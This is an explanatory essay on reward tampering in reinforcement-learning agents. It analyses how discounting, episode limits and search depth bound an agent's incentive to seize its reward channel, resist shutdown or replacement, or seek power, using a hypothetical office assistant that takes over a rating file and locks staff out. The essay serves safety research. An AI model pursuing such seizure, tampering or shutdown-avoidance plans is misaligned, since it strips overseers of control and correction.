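# Planning horizon, discounting and search depth as limits on plans to seize reward

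## Reward-seizure plans and the limits on an agent's foresight

In reinforcement learning, a program chooses its actions to collect a numerical reward. That reward reaches the program by some physical route, and a capable enough program may earn more by taking control of the route than by doing the work its designers intended, which researchers call wireheading or reward tampering. Taking control usually requires a long preparation that earns little or nothing until the end, so a program that looks only a short way ahead may have no reason to choose such a plan, or may never find it. How much protection this gives, and whether it lasts as programs gain computing power, depends on what limits the program's foresight.

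### Terms, with an office assistant as the example

Suppose a company runs a program that answers letters, books travel and drafts reports. After each task, an employee rates the result from 0 to 1, a script writes the rating to a file on a computer in the building, and the program reads the file. In the terms of OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*, the program is the agent, and the letters, the employee and the computer are part of its environment. The number the agent reads after each action is the reward. The agent acts to maximize the return, which is the sum of rewards over time.

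The reward channel is the path from the employee's judgement through the script and the file to the assistant. A reward-seizure plan is a sequence of actions that ends with the assistant in control of that path. For example, the assistant might spend weeks acquiring an administrator's password, then fill the file with 1s and lock the staff out. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tampering with the mechanism that computes the reward from tampering with the information that reaches it. The assistant could do the first by rewriting the script and the second by sending the employee doctored evidence of its work.

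Most reinforcement learning agents give less weight to later rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so the agent maximizes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. A steady reward of 1 per step then adds up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is also the usual measure of the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. According to *Universal Intelligence* (2007), an agent with γ = 0.95 will not plan further than about 20 steps ahead.

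Definitions of the effective horizon differ, and the differences are large enough to cause confusion. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, calls 1/(1−γ) the "quasi-horizon" and reserves "effective horizon" for the number of steps that hold half of the total weight. *AIXIjs* (2017) and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) let the reader choose the share; for a constant γ, the horizon that leaves out a share ε of the weight is log ε / log γ, rounded up. Worked out for four common values of γ, the definitions give:

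| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Steps holding half the weight | Steps holding 95% of the weight | Weight of a reward 200 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 29 | less than a billionth |
| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | 59 | 0.00004 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 299 | 0.13 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 0.82 |

None of these figures is a hard cutoff. At γ = 0.99, rewards more than 100 steps away still hold about 37% of the total weight, and a large enough distant reward can outweigh a small nearby one. A myopic agent chooses actions only for rewards within a short horizon, at the extreme a single step.

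An episode, by contrast, is a stretch of interaction with a fixed end, after which rewards no longer count at all for the agent's current choices. In Stanford's *RL Basics*, the state in which an episode ends has value zero because no reward follows it. If the company ends the assistant's episode every Friday and counts only the ratings up to then, a plan that would bring high ratings only on the following Monday has no value on Wednesday, however high those ratings would be.

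A moving window is a planning horizon of fixed length that shifts forward with every step, so that the assistant always plans for, say, the next ten ratings. Agents with a moving window can change their plans in a way that agents with a constant discount factor do not. Hutter gives an example in which an agent can collect a single reward whenever it likes, and the reward grows slightly the longer it waits. With a window of two steps, the best plan is always to wait one step and collect on the next. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent waits forever and earns nothing. An assistant with a moving window could put off a seizure indefinitely for the same reason, if each delay made the gain a little larger.

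The remaining terms describe how an agent computes its plans. Search depth is the number of steps a planner simulates before it stops, and a rollout is one simulated sequence of future actions and outcomes. Chess programs typically stop after some number of moves and score the position with a value function, which estimates the future reward to expect from a given state. For the office assistant, a value function might rate "holding the administrator's password" as a promising state even if the planner never simulates what the assistant would do with it.

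### The argument that an advanced agent would seize its reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent planning over the long term would take control of its reward channel. The designers mean the reward to refer to something in the world, such as a well-written report, but the agent sees only the reward. A high rating after a good report fits two hypotheses equally well, that good reports bring reward and that a high number in the file where the rating is recorded brings reward. If nobody has interfered with the file, no past observation can distinguish between them.

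In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explained the next step with a box that displays how good the world is as a number and a camera that reads the number and passes it to the agent. He calls the hypothesis that reward follows the number on the box "distal" and the hypothesis that reward follows the number the camera sees "proximal". The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward is then the number on the paper, which shows that the proximal hypothesis is right.

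The obvious remedy is to show the agent such cases in advance, with a button that marks the resulting rewards as invalid. Cohen replies that the proximal hypothesis can easily be amended to account for the button, so that reward is what the camera sees when nobody has pressed it. He leaves open whether enough such additions could make the hypothesis so complicated that an agent would disregard it.

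An agent that has settled on the proximal hypothesis gains by controlling what the camera sees. In Cohen's account, this takes a long plan. If the agent only overwrote the score, the operators would notice and shut it down, and a day of perfect scores is worth little to an agent that counts reward over the next million years. It therefore has to put itself beyond interference first, which in his view means taking over the world. Afterwards it would keep devoting resources to security, because any further reduction in the small chance of losing control raises its expected return.

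Each step of this reasoning depends on the agent's horizon. An assistant that counts only the next five ratings loses nothing it values if it is shut down tomorrow. It has no reason to pursue a long campaign to secure the computer, but a quick edit to the file, if possible, looks better to it than to a far-sighted agent with more future reward to lose. A short horizon discourages only long plans, so how much safety it provides depends on whether short ones exist.

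Cohen sets out the six assumptions behind the argument in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay he wrote for a prize competition. In plain words:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about how its environment works at least as well as a human does. Cohen's example is an agent that talks with depressed patients: it could hardly do better than a human therapist if its guesses about the causes of a patient's depression were worse.
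2. The agent weighs the costs and benefits of finding things out, and acts on the result. Cohen has himself designed a "pessimistic" agent for which this fails, so he does not take it for granted.
3. The agent does not start with an overwhelming bias against the hypothesis that reward comes from its physical implementation. A chess program probably does have such a bias, since "reward comes from winning at chess" is far simpler to specify than a world that contains a computer, a simulated game and a memory cell.
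4. Experiments that tell the two hypotheses apart exist and cost little. A short horizon weakens this assumption, because the experiment then takes up a larger part of the time the agent counts.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably manage it. Cohen's design for a Boxed Myopic AI, which shuts the agent and its operator away together for the length of an episode, is an attempt to supply such an argument.
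6. An advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any game that it is possible to win. The game here is a contest with people over the resources that would keep the reward safe.

Long-term planning is part of the description of the agent to which the list of assumptions applies, not an item on the list. Cohen accepts that a sufficiently myopic agent should not behave as the argument predicts, but he doubts that developers will be content with one. He puts the chance that the assumption that the agent loses little by experimenting fails for at least 30% of very advanced agents at 30%, and the chance that it fails for at least 90% of them at 3%. Both figures concern agents run by people who are not trying to avoid the problem, and Cohen deliberately tilted both toward optimism. They are one author's judgement about what developers will want and are not based on measurement.

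A more basic objection is that trained agents may not pursue reward at all. The interviewer raised it with Cohen, citing a post in which Alex Turner argues that reward is not the optimization target. On this view, training uses reward to select agents, much as a breeder selects dogs, and the selected agent need not have any notion of reward. Cohen responds with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use the first few plays of each game to work out what raises the score, and then raise it, which amounts to pursuing reward deliberately. He adds that an agent that can use this strategy would try it in other settings too.

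The reply is persuasive for agents that keep learning from rewards while they work. It is less persuasive for an agent that stopped learning before deployment. Cohen concedes that such an agent cannot run the experiments his argument requires, though he expects few developers to give up continual learning without a good reason. Whether a particular trained system pursues its reward therefore has to be tested, and the question of how a short horizon affects reward seizure applies only to systems that do.

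### What an idealized maximizer leaves out

Cohen and colleagues analyse a "formal idealized agent" that acts on the plan with the highest expected return, and their analysis does not count the work of finding that plan. Everitt and colleagues distinguish an agent's instrumental goals from its ability to act on them. They call an outcome an instrumental goal when the agent has the power to bring it about and would observe more reward as a result. They say such goals matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them, and they wrote in 2021 that agents at the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering.

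A planner that does pursue reward can fall short of the ideal in its values or in the depth or thoroughness of its search. Suppose the office assistant needs 200 steps to secure the computer, receives no reward during those steps, and then receives a rating of 1 at every step.

With γ = 0.95, the assistant places almost no value on the payoff. An endless run of perfect ratings that begins 200 steps from now is worth about 0.0007 to it today, less than a thousandth of one perfect rating on the next letter. Even if the assistant fully understands the plan and correctly predicts its outcome, it will still answer the letter. If the episode ends before step 200, the payoff is worth nothing to it.

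If the assistant has γ = 0.999, the discounted reward from seizure is large. But if it simulates only ten steps ahead, every future it examines that begins with the seizure plan contains ten steps of preparation without reward. The reward comes after the simulation ends, so the plan looks like a loss unless a value function applied at the tenth step assigns some value to the position the assistant has reached.

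Finally, suppose the same assistant simulates 300 steps ahead but runs only a thousand rollouts. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰⁰ sequences for the first 200 steps, so a thousand rollouts may well include none that ends with the assistant in control of the computer. The assistant would then miss the plan, even though the payoff is within its search depth and it would value the payoff highly.

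### Why more compute affects each limit differently

In all of these cases, an evaluator sees the assistant go on answering letters. Its behaviour differs between the cases when the company moves the assistant to a machine with a thousand times the computing power.

More compute does not remove the limit that discounting sets on an agent's plans. Even AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power, needs someone to choose its horizon, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls that choice the only significant arbitrary element in the model. Extra compute makes a discounting agent follow its discounted objective more exactly, so an assistant that declines a 200-step plan because its discounted value is too low will decline it more reliably. Seizing the reward could still become worthwhile in two ways. A stronger planner may find that it can secure the computer in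 15 steps instead of 200, which brings the payoff within the same horizon. The horizon may also grow. Hutter notes that for any effective horizon some task needs a longer one (five steps are enough for noughts and crosses but far too few for chess), which gives developers with ambitious tasks a reason to raise γ. He also studies discounts that lengthen the horizon automatically. If the reward at step k has a weight of 1/(k(k+1)), the horizon that holds half the remaining weight always equals the agent's age, so it is 100 steps at step 100 and a million steps at step one million.

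More compute deepens the search, but slowly. In a search that examines every sequence of actions, each further step multiplies the number of sequences by the number of available actions. With ten actions, a thousandfold increase in compute adds three steps, which takes the assistant from ten to thirteen when it needs 200. A good value function helps far more than extra compute, since it can let a shallow search take a distant payoff into account.

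Additional rollouts most directly improve the odds of finding a plan that lies within the search depth, since each one is another chance to come across it. A planner that concentrates its rollouts where earlier ones went well needs fewer of them. Cohen expects such search failures to become rarer as agents advance, though he is discussing a different danger, that an agent with no incentive to gain power might seek it anyway because it optimizes badly. Weak search is therefore an unreliable safeguard even while it lasts. It can keep an agent from finding a seizure plan that would benefit it, but it can also lead an agent to seek power when its own objective does not favour doing so.

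Everitt and colleagues look for designs in which tampering is not an instrumental goal, reasoning that these will hold up however capable the agent becomes. Steep discounting and short episodes come closer to that standard than shallow or sparse search does, because they reduce what the agent gains from tampering. They still fall short, because they make a reward worthless to the agent only if it comes late enough.

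Testing the assistant with more compute cannot by itself show which limit is at work. If it behaves the same after a thousandfold increase, it may be discounting the payoff, or it may have gained three steps of depth when it needed 190. A better test is to give the assistant the complete plan and have it simulate that one sequence to the end. An assistant that had missed the plan or stopped its simulations too early will now prefer the plan to answering letters, while one that discounts steeply will value the plan at 0.0007 and keep answering letters.

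## A discounting agent that chooses between working and seizing

The office assistant's choice between answering letters and taking over the rating file can be worked out by hand. Suppose honest work earns it an average rating of r per step. If it tries to take over the file, it first spends k steps preparing, earning c per step, and then succeeds with probability p. If it succeeds, it gives itself a rating of R at every step for ever. If it fails, the staff discover the attempt and switch it off, so it receives nothing more. The assumption that control lasts for ever is the one that most favours seizing, and it matches the outcome that worries researchers. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes an agent that neutralizes everyone who could threaten its control and so secures the maximal reward from then on.

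### The longest preparation worth making

To an agent with a constant discount factor γ, a reward of r at every step is worth r/(1−γ). Seizing is worth c(1−γᵏ)/(1−γ) for the k steps of preparation, plus γᵏpR/(1−γ) for what comes afterwards. The factor 1/(1−γ) appears everywhere and cancels, so the assistant does better by seizing when

c(1 − γᵏ) + γᵏpR > r,

which rearranges to

γᵏ(pR − c) > r − c.

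The right-hand side is the reward that the assistant gives up at each step by preparing instead of working. The left-hand side is the improvement it expects after the attempt, discounted for k steps of delay. Solving for k gives the break-even plan length, the largest whole number below ln((pR−c)/(r−c)) / ln(1/γ).

With a maximum rating of R = 1, the longest preparation that is worth making comes out as follows, in steps:

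| Case | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work pays 0.5, preparation pays nothing, 90% chance of success | 5 | 58 | 587 |
| Same, but success is certain | 6 | 68 | 692 |
| Same, but 60% chance of success | 1 | 18 | 182 |
| Same as the top row, but preparation pays 0.45 | 20 | 218 | 2,196 |
| Same as the top row, but work pays 0.8 | 1 | 11 | 117 |

In the top row, the break-even plan length is between 0.5 and 0.6 times the effective horizon at all three values of γ. The multiple differs in the other rows, but the break-even length still grows roughly in proportion to the horizon. A developer who raises γ from 0.99 to 0.999 so that the assistant will take on longer projects therefore makes it willing to spend about ten times as long preparing a seizure. Better odds of success matter much less, since going from a 90% chance to certainty at γ = 0.99 adds ten steps to the break-even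 length.

Each completed step shortens the remaining preparation, so an assistant with a constant γ that has reason to start the plan has more reason to continue it. An agent with a different discount curve can lose this consistency. Actual planners also change their behaviour abruptly as γ rises. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), an agent took a small immediate reward at every γ up to 0.4 and waited for a larger delayed one from 0.6 upwards.

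### What the preparation costs

Discounting gives much less protection when the assistant can prepare and still earn nearly its usual ratings. At γ = 0.99, it would refuse the 200-step plan if it earned nothing while preparing, because the threshold is then 58 steps. If it earns 0.45 while preparing, against 0.5 for honest work, the threshold rises to 218 steps and it accepts the plan.

The assistant cannot get this advantage by spreading the same labour over more steps. Suppose the plan needs 58 steps of full-time effort, and the assistant gives it a tenth of its time. It now loses only 0.05 per step, but the preparation takes 580 steps, well beyond 218. It loses the same amount of work in total and gets the seized reward later, so an impatient agent would rather prepare quickly, unless haste makes the staff more likely to notice. The plans that benefit from a high c consist mostly of waiting,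 for instance for an administrator to log in, because the assistant can answer letters meanwhile.

If preparing doesn't reduce the assistant's reward, so that c = r, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero and γ drops out. Preparing could have no effect on reward if the assistant's ordinary duties already included maintaining the computer that holds the file. Since pR = 0.9 exceeds r = 0.5, the assistant then seizes however steeply it discounts and however long the plan. For a plan of 1,000 steps at γ = 0.9, the advantage of seizing is less than 10⁻⁴⁵ of a single rating. An exact maximizer would act on that difference, but any real program would lose it in rounding errors and estimation noise. For plans of ordinary length, the advantage is large enough to notice.

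Preparing to seize the reward can even earn more reward than working, and a lower γ can then make the agent more likely to choose seizure. For example, the assistant might raise its average rating to 0.55 by flattering the employee while it works on the file, then make an attempt 20 steps later that has only a 30% chance of success and otherwise gets it shut down. With γ = 0.99 it declines this plan, because 20 steps of higher ratings do not make up for a probable shutdown. With γ = 0.9 it accepts, because the shutdown is far enough away to be heavily discounted.

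### A fixed end in place of a discount

Now suppose the assistant counts all rewards equally, but only up to the end of a T-step episode. Working earns rT and seizing earns ck + pR(T−k), so seizing earns more when k is less than T(pR−r)/(pR−c). With the numbers from the top row of the table, k must be under 0.44T. If each step of preparation earns 0.45, the limit is 0.89T.

The incentive to seize depends on the number of steps remaining, so it weakens as the end approaches. A 30-step plan is worth starting only if at least 68 steps remain. An assistant that finds such a plan on Thursday afternoon may have no reason to start it if its episode ends on Friday, whereas an agent with a constant γ would judge the plan the same way on any day.

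Developers could use the formula to choose an episode length, but they would need to know the fastest possible route to a seizure. If that route takes 200 steps of preparation that earn no reward, the assistant has no reason to take it in episodes of up to 450 steps. The limit drops to 225 steps if the preparation earns 0.45. It drops to 200 if the assistant loses no reward by preparing, because even a single step of perfect ratings at the end is then a gain. Preparing often loses no reward when the only reward is one score at the end of a task, as it is for many language-model agents, because the earlier steps earn nothing anyway.

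### Rewards without a ceiling

Discounting limits the plans in the table partly because ratings cannot exceed 1. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent whose reward has no such cap. The agent makes paperclips and reads its reward function from an input terminal, which its owners can use to correct the function later. It can either make ten paperclips and earn 10, or type a new reward function into the terminal, which earns nothing now and 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ at the next step. Typing the new function is better for any γ above about 10⁻⁹⁹⁹⁹. Holtman adds that if people stood in the way, a 1% chance of winning would be enough for the agent to start a fight.

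His agent waits only one step for its reward, but the break-even formula shows how much longer it would wait. If the office assistant receives 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ at every step after a successful seizure, and the other values stay as in the top row of the table, then at γ = 0.9 it accepts about 218,500 steps of preparation without reward, compared with five before. Cutting the chance of success from 90% to 1% shortens this by only 43 steps. Even at γ = 0.5, where the effective horizon is two steps, it accepts more than 33,000 steps.

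The standard 64-bit number format cannot represent anything above about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, but at γ = 0.9 that limit still allows up to 6,742 steps of preparation. A ceiling of 1 limits preparation far more, provided that the assistant cannot remove it. If the assistant also takes over the script that caps the ratings, the ceiling in the formula should be the largest number the program can read, not the cap its designers wrote.

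Holtman's remedy keeps the discount factor unchanged but makes the agent judge all future steps by the reward function that the terminal holds now. Typing in a new function later would not change the agent's calculations and would lose it ten paperclips. The agent therefore has no direct reason to tamper with the signal, although it might still take the terminal apart for scrap metal.

### Finding out whether seizing would work

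The example so far assumes the assistant already knows that controlling the file brings reward. In Cohen and colleagues' argument, an agent must first discover this by experiment. They assume that such experiments sacrifice little reward, which becomes less plausible as the horizon shortens. If the assistant experiments for ten steps without reward, it loses 65% of its total discounted value at γ = 0.9, about 10% at γ = 0.99 and 1% at γ = 0.999.

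Whether a test is worth running depends on what the assistant could learn from it. Suppose the assistant gives even odds to the hypothesis that its reward follows the number in the file, and has a five-step plan to seize the reward that succeeds 90% of the time if the hypothesis is right and never if it is wrong. Without a test, the plan has a 45% chance of success, and answering letters is better. With a test, the assistant can seize if the hypothesis holds and go back to work if it does not. At γ = 0.99, a test of up to 30 steps is worth running. At γ = 0.9, even a one-step test is not, although the assistant would carry out the five-step plan if it already knew the hypothesis was right.

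Impatience thus protects the channel in two ways, by making the assistant unwilling to prepare and unwilling to experiment. The second protection depends on there being no experiment that sacrifices less reward. Cohen points out in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* that the relevant experiment is the one that sacrifices the least, and he doubts that people could block every experiment that sacrifices little for an advanced agent. The assistant may also get the evidence without experimenting. If an employee mistypes a rating and the assistant receives the mistyped number, it learns what the experiment would have shown, and at γ = 0.9 it now goes ahead with the five-step plan.

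### Power at different discount rates

Control of a reward channel is a form of power, and Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, studied how many different goals would lead an agent to seek power. He measures the power of a state by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over a range of possible reward functions. This equals (1−γ)/γ times the average of V*(s) − R(s), where V*(s) is the highest discounted return from state s and R(s) is the reward for being in s. Because the measure depends on the discount factor γ, the same state can be powerful for a patient agent and weak for an impatient one. An appendix gives cases in which the action that gains power at γ near 0 differs from the one that gains power at γ near 1.

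A central proposition in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) holds at every discount factor γ from 0 to 1. It compares a narrower action with a wider one, and applies when relabelling the states can match every future the narrower action allows to a future the wider action allows, and the narrower action never leads back to the present state. The wider action then tends to bring at least as much power, and tends to be optimal, for most distributions of reward functions. "Most" means that, among the distributions produced by relabelling the states, at least as many favour the wider action as favour the narrower one.

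The paired futures deliver their rewards after equal delays, so the agent loses nothing by keeping its options open, and γ drops out as it did when preparation was free in the office. γ starts to matter when the agent must take a detour to reach the extra options. For example, an agent might choose between shutting down, which gives a reward of x at every later step, and continuing, which gives y once and then lets it settle permanently in whichever of three states has the highest reward. If all five rewards are drawn at random between 0 and 1, continuing is optimal in a share 0.5 + 0.25γ of the draws. For a fully myopic agent that share is half, so it has no tendency towards either continuing or shutting down. The share rises to 72.5% at γ = 0.9 and nearly 75% at γ = 0.99.

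Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár proved a related result for agents in situations that their training did not cover. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates it for a reward function under which shutting down is optimal. If the reward of the shutdown state is swapped with that of a state to which the agent can keep returning, shutting down is no longer optimal for a sufficiently high γ. For example, suppose shutting down gives a reward of 0.6 at every step, and the alternative gives 0.5 but takes one more step to reach, with no reward for that step. The agent shuts down. After the swap, it chooses the alternative only if 0.6γ exceeds 0.5, so γ must be above about 0.83.

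Using such counts to predict how trained systems will behave requires assuming that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. Thorstad finds this implausible. Someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, and he argues that current AI systems similarly apply lessons from familiar cases to new ones. This is a good reason not to treat the share of reward functions as a probability. It matters less for the office assistant, because the problem description specifies its single goal, high ratings.

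### Patience and the shutdown button

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves the theorem that comes closest to the break-even formula. The theorem concerns agents that could interfere with their own shutdown button, as a reward-seizing agent would have to do. The paper represents a course of events as a list of utilities, one for each timestep, which ends with the word "shutdown" if someone presses the button. An agent is patient in a given case if it would give up an amount e of utility early for some larger amount later, and would refuse an extra e early if it had to give up a larger amount later.

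The theorem assumes that the agent can rank any two options, that its rankings are transitive, and that its preference between two options does not depend on what else is on offer. It also assumes that the agent is indifferent between courses of events with the same shutdown time and the same utility at each step. Under these assumptions, whenever the agent is patient, it prefers giving up e early and collecting the larger amount later to keeping e and being shut down before the later step, or it prefers being shut down to taking the extra e and carrying on with less, or both. The more patient the agent, the larger e can be for a given later amount.

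The proof has two cases, because the agent can rank carrying on as usual against shutdown. If it likes carrying on at least as much as shutdown, it prefers the patient trade to carrying on, and so by transitivity to shutdown. If it prefers shutdown to carrying on, it also prefers shutdown to the impatient trade, which it likes less than carrying on.

Thornley illustrates the drawback with an agent whose goal is to discover facts. To be of much use, he argues, it should prefer 101 facts at the second step to 50 facts at the first. Such an agent will also forgo the 50 facts if doing so prevents a shutdown at the second step and lets it discover 101 instead. For an agent with a constant discount factor, this preference requires only that γ exceed 50/101, or about 0.495. An effective horizon of two steps (γ = 0.5) is enough, and an agent with γ = 0.9 would give up as many as 90 facts.

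Thornley therefore sees a trade-off. Agents without even minimal patience would seem to people to be "flailing wildly", but each increase in patience makes an agent more useful and also willing to sacrifice more to manipulate its button. He still considers training impatient agents a promising approach, but says its success depends on whether people can keep the sacrifice that manipulation requires greater than the agent will accept. In the office, the company could do this by lengthening the route to the administrator's password, lowering the odds of success, or making sure that no part of the route overlaps with ordinary duties.

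Thorstad mainly objects to another of Thornley's theorems, which says that agents act on their preference for having the button pressed or unpressed. An agent may prefer to keep running in general and still prefer to stop when someone asks it to, just as Thorstad's dog would like to eat what it has found on a walk but drops it on command. A request to stop is also evidence that carrying on could end badly. Both points are good ones if the agent cares about what people want. An agent that cares only about the numbers from its reward channel would learn from the request mainly that those numbers may soon stop.

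Thornley now hopes to avoid the theorem by dropping the assumption that the agent can rank any two options. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds that contained a button for postponing the end of the run. Coins earned less reward the more often an agent had already chosen runs of the same length, so the agents learned to pick a length at random and collect as much as they could within it. Such an agent can have a high γ without giving up reward to avoid shutdown, because γ affects only its choices between runs of equal length. Thorstad objects that the agent will pass up longer runs no matter how many coins they offer. The design also does not address plans to seize reward that leave the time of shutdown unchanged. The agent still ranks these plans by reward, and within a run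 of T steps the limit of 0.44T applies as before.

### Steps and clock time

All of these thresholds are measured in steps, and Thornley notes in a footnote that the length of a step depends on how often the agent acts. At γ = 0.99, the break-even length of 58 steps is 58 seconds for an agent that acts every second and 58 days for one that acts once a day.

Acting faster makes a plan less attractive if the plan depends on outside events. Suppose the assistant has to wait a week for the administrator to log in. If it acts every minute, it waits 10,080 steps, and discounting at γ = 0.99 divides the reward by about 10⁴⁴. If it acts once a day with the same γ, it waits seven steps, the reward keeps 93% of its value, and the seizure is well worth it. A plan that consists of the assistant's own work, such as searching 200 folders for a password, takes the same number of steps at any speed, so faster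 hardware finishes it sooner but does not change whether it is worth starting.

The horizon in hours therefore depends on both γ and the length of a step. If a developer doubles the rate of action, keeping the same horizon in hours requires replacing γ with its square root, so 0.99 becomes about 0.995. The horizon in hours can also grow while γ stays the same. An assistant that could once only type a line at a time might later be able to launch a program that runs overnight, so that a night's preparation counts as a single step.

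### When honest work already pays well

The last row of the table shows the effect of higher ratings for honest work. At a rating of 0.8, the break-even plan length at γ = 0.99 falls from 58 steps to 11. At 0.9 there is no break-even length, because pR is also 0.9 and the assistant gains nothing by seizing the channel. This holds for every γ, however close to 1, as long as the preparation earns no more reward than the work. Generous ratings thus protect the channel even from very patient agents, which discounting does not. But an employee who rates nearly everything 0.9 gives the assistant little information about which letters were good.

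The protection depends on the assistant's chance of success. If the assistant raises that chance from 90% to 99%, a plan of up to 9 steps becomes worthwhile again at γ = 0.99, and one of up to 95 steps at γ = 0.999.

The choice also depends on how secure the assistant's job is, since the calculation so far has assumed that it can work forever. Suppose that at every step the company has a one-in-a-thousand chance of replacing the assistant, which would then receive nothing more, and that a successful seizure would end this risk. Suppose also that honest work gives a reward of 0.95 per step, while the assistant expects 0.9 per step from a seizure. At γ = 0.9 the assistant still prefers to work, because it gives little weight to the distant steps by which it might have been replaced. At γ = 0.99 it will seize if the preparation takes no more than 3 steps. At γ = 0.999 it will prepare for up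 to 319 steps without reward to remove the risk of replacement, even though work gives more reward per step than the seizure.

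## A tree-search agent offered a large delayed reward

The break-even formula assumes an agent that compares its options exactly, but a program that plans by sampling possible futures only approximates this comparison. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) ran one such program under three kinds of discounting and recorded when it gave up a small immediate reward for a large one six steps away.

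The experiment involves no reward tampering. Both rewards are legitimate, nobody supervises the agent, and no attempt can fail. The large reward represents any payoff that arrives late and is much larger than the ordinary one, as the payoff from seizing a reward channel might be.

### The environment and the search settings

At every step the agent has two actions. One gives a reward of 4 and returns the agent to its starting state. The other moves the agent one state further along a chain and gives nothing until the sixth move in a row, which gives 1,000. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward earns 792 and always pursuing the large one earns 33,000.

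The agent is AIμ, a relative of AIXI that knows the true rules of its environment, so ignorance of the reward of 1,000 cannot explain any short-sighted behaviour. It plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its rollouts on actions that did well in earlier ones. An exploration constant sets how readily the search returns to actions that look worse. For the first two kinds of discounting, Lamont and colleagues used a search depth of 10 steps, 10,000 rollouts and a constant of 0.01. For the third, they used 7 steps, 100,000 rollouts and a constant of 0.001.

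These settings are generous for such a small problem. With two actions there are 1,024 ten-step sequences and 128 seven-step sequences, so trying each one once would have found the best plan exactly. An exact planner's choices are therefore easy to work out by hand. The right-hand column below shows the results of that calculation, which do not appear in the paper.

| Discounting | What the agent did | What an exact planner would do |
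|---|---|---|
| Constant γ | Took the 4 up to γ = 0.4, wavered at 0.5, pursued the 1,000 from 0.6 | Switch to the 1,000 at a γ of about 0.36 or 0.44 |
| Hyperbolic, κ from 1.0 to 3.0 | Changed its behaviour at κ = 1.8 | Pursue the 1,000 at every κ in the range |
| Power, exponent 1.01 | Took the 4 for about 100 steps, then moved gradually to the 1,000 | Pursue the 1,000 from the first step |

### A constant discount factor

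The agent with a constant γ behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Taking the 4 at every step is worth 4/(1−γ). Pursuing the 1,000 every six steps is worth 1,000γ⁵/(1−γ⁶) if the first large reward lies five steps after the first move, so the agent should switch to the large reward at γ ≈ 0.36. If the first large reward lies six steps away, the numerator becomes 1,000γ⁶ and the switch comes at about 0.44. It is unclear from the paper which delay applies, although its remark that a search needs at least seven steps to notice the reward fits the longer one.

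At γ = 0.5, where the agent chose inconsistently, an exact planner would pursue the 1,000 on either count. Lamont and colleagues suggest that the two policies have nearly equal value there and that the search is too inaccurate to separate them. Calculated by hand, though, the large reward is worth about 16 or 32, depending on the count, and the small one is worth 8. The gap becomes narrow only inside the search, which divides every estimate by the search horizon times the range of rewards, here 10,000. This shrinks a lead of 8 to 24 points to between one and two thousandths, about the size of the bonus that the search gives to an action it has tried only a few hundred times.

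Search errors thus made the agent look more impatient than it was. Someone inferring its discount factor from its choices at γ = 0.5 would have guessed too low.

The switch comes at such a low γ because the payoff is so large. Pursuing it averages 167 per step, about 42 times the ordinary reward. The office assistant would get only 0.9 per step by seizing its reward, compared with 0.5 otherwise, so it would need a γ of about 0.91 for the seizure to be worth six steps of preparation without reward.

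### The agent that always planned to start on the next step

Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward d steps away a weight of 1/(1+κd), so the weight falls quickly at first and slowly later. A larger κ makes the agent more impatient. The values tested ranged from 1.0 to 3.0 in steps of 0.2.

Two versions of the paper report opposite results. In the full text, the agent is short-sighted for κ up to 1.8 and far-sighted above that. In the extended abstract, which Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) published in conference proceedings, the agent is far-sighted below 1.8 and short-sighted at 1.8 and above. Only the extended abstract's result fits the definition of κ, so the full text's is probably a mistake.

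At each of the 200 steps, the agent with κ = 1.8 planned to take the 4 now, then make six moves along the chain and collect the 1,000. It took the 4 every time and never started along the chain. The paper describes it as "eternally procrastinating".

An exact planner would not have procrastinated at κ = 1.8. The 1,000 is worth 100 to the agent if it starts at once and about 85 if it starts one step later, so waiting loses 15 and gains 4. Postponing is better only once κ reaches about 8, or between 5 and 6 if the large reward is six steps away, which is well outside the range tested. Failure to find the plan cannot explain the delay, since the agent's own plan contained all six moves. Random error also seems unlikely, because it would hardly produce the same plan 200 times. The program may use a steeper discount curve than the one printed in the paper, but the published results are not enough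 to tell. The authors specify one version of their code for the hyperbolic experiments and warn that later versions may need different search settings.

Theory predicts this procrastination in a hyperbolically discounting agent under the right circumstances, but the value of κ at which it begins is uncertain.

### One hundred short-sighted steps under power discounting

Power discounting gives the reward at step t a weight of t raised to a negative power, here −1.01. The weight depends on the step at which the reward arrives, not on how long the agent has to wait for it. At step 1, a reward five steps later has about a sixth of the weight of an immediate one. At step 100, a reward five steps later has 95% of the weight of an immediate one. The agent's effective horizon therefore lengthens over time.

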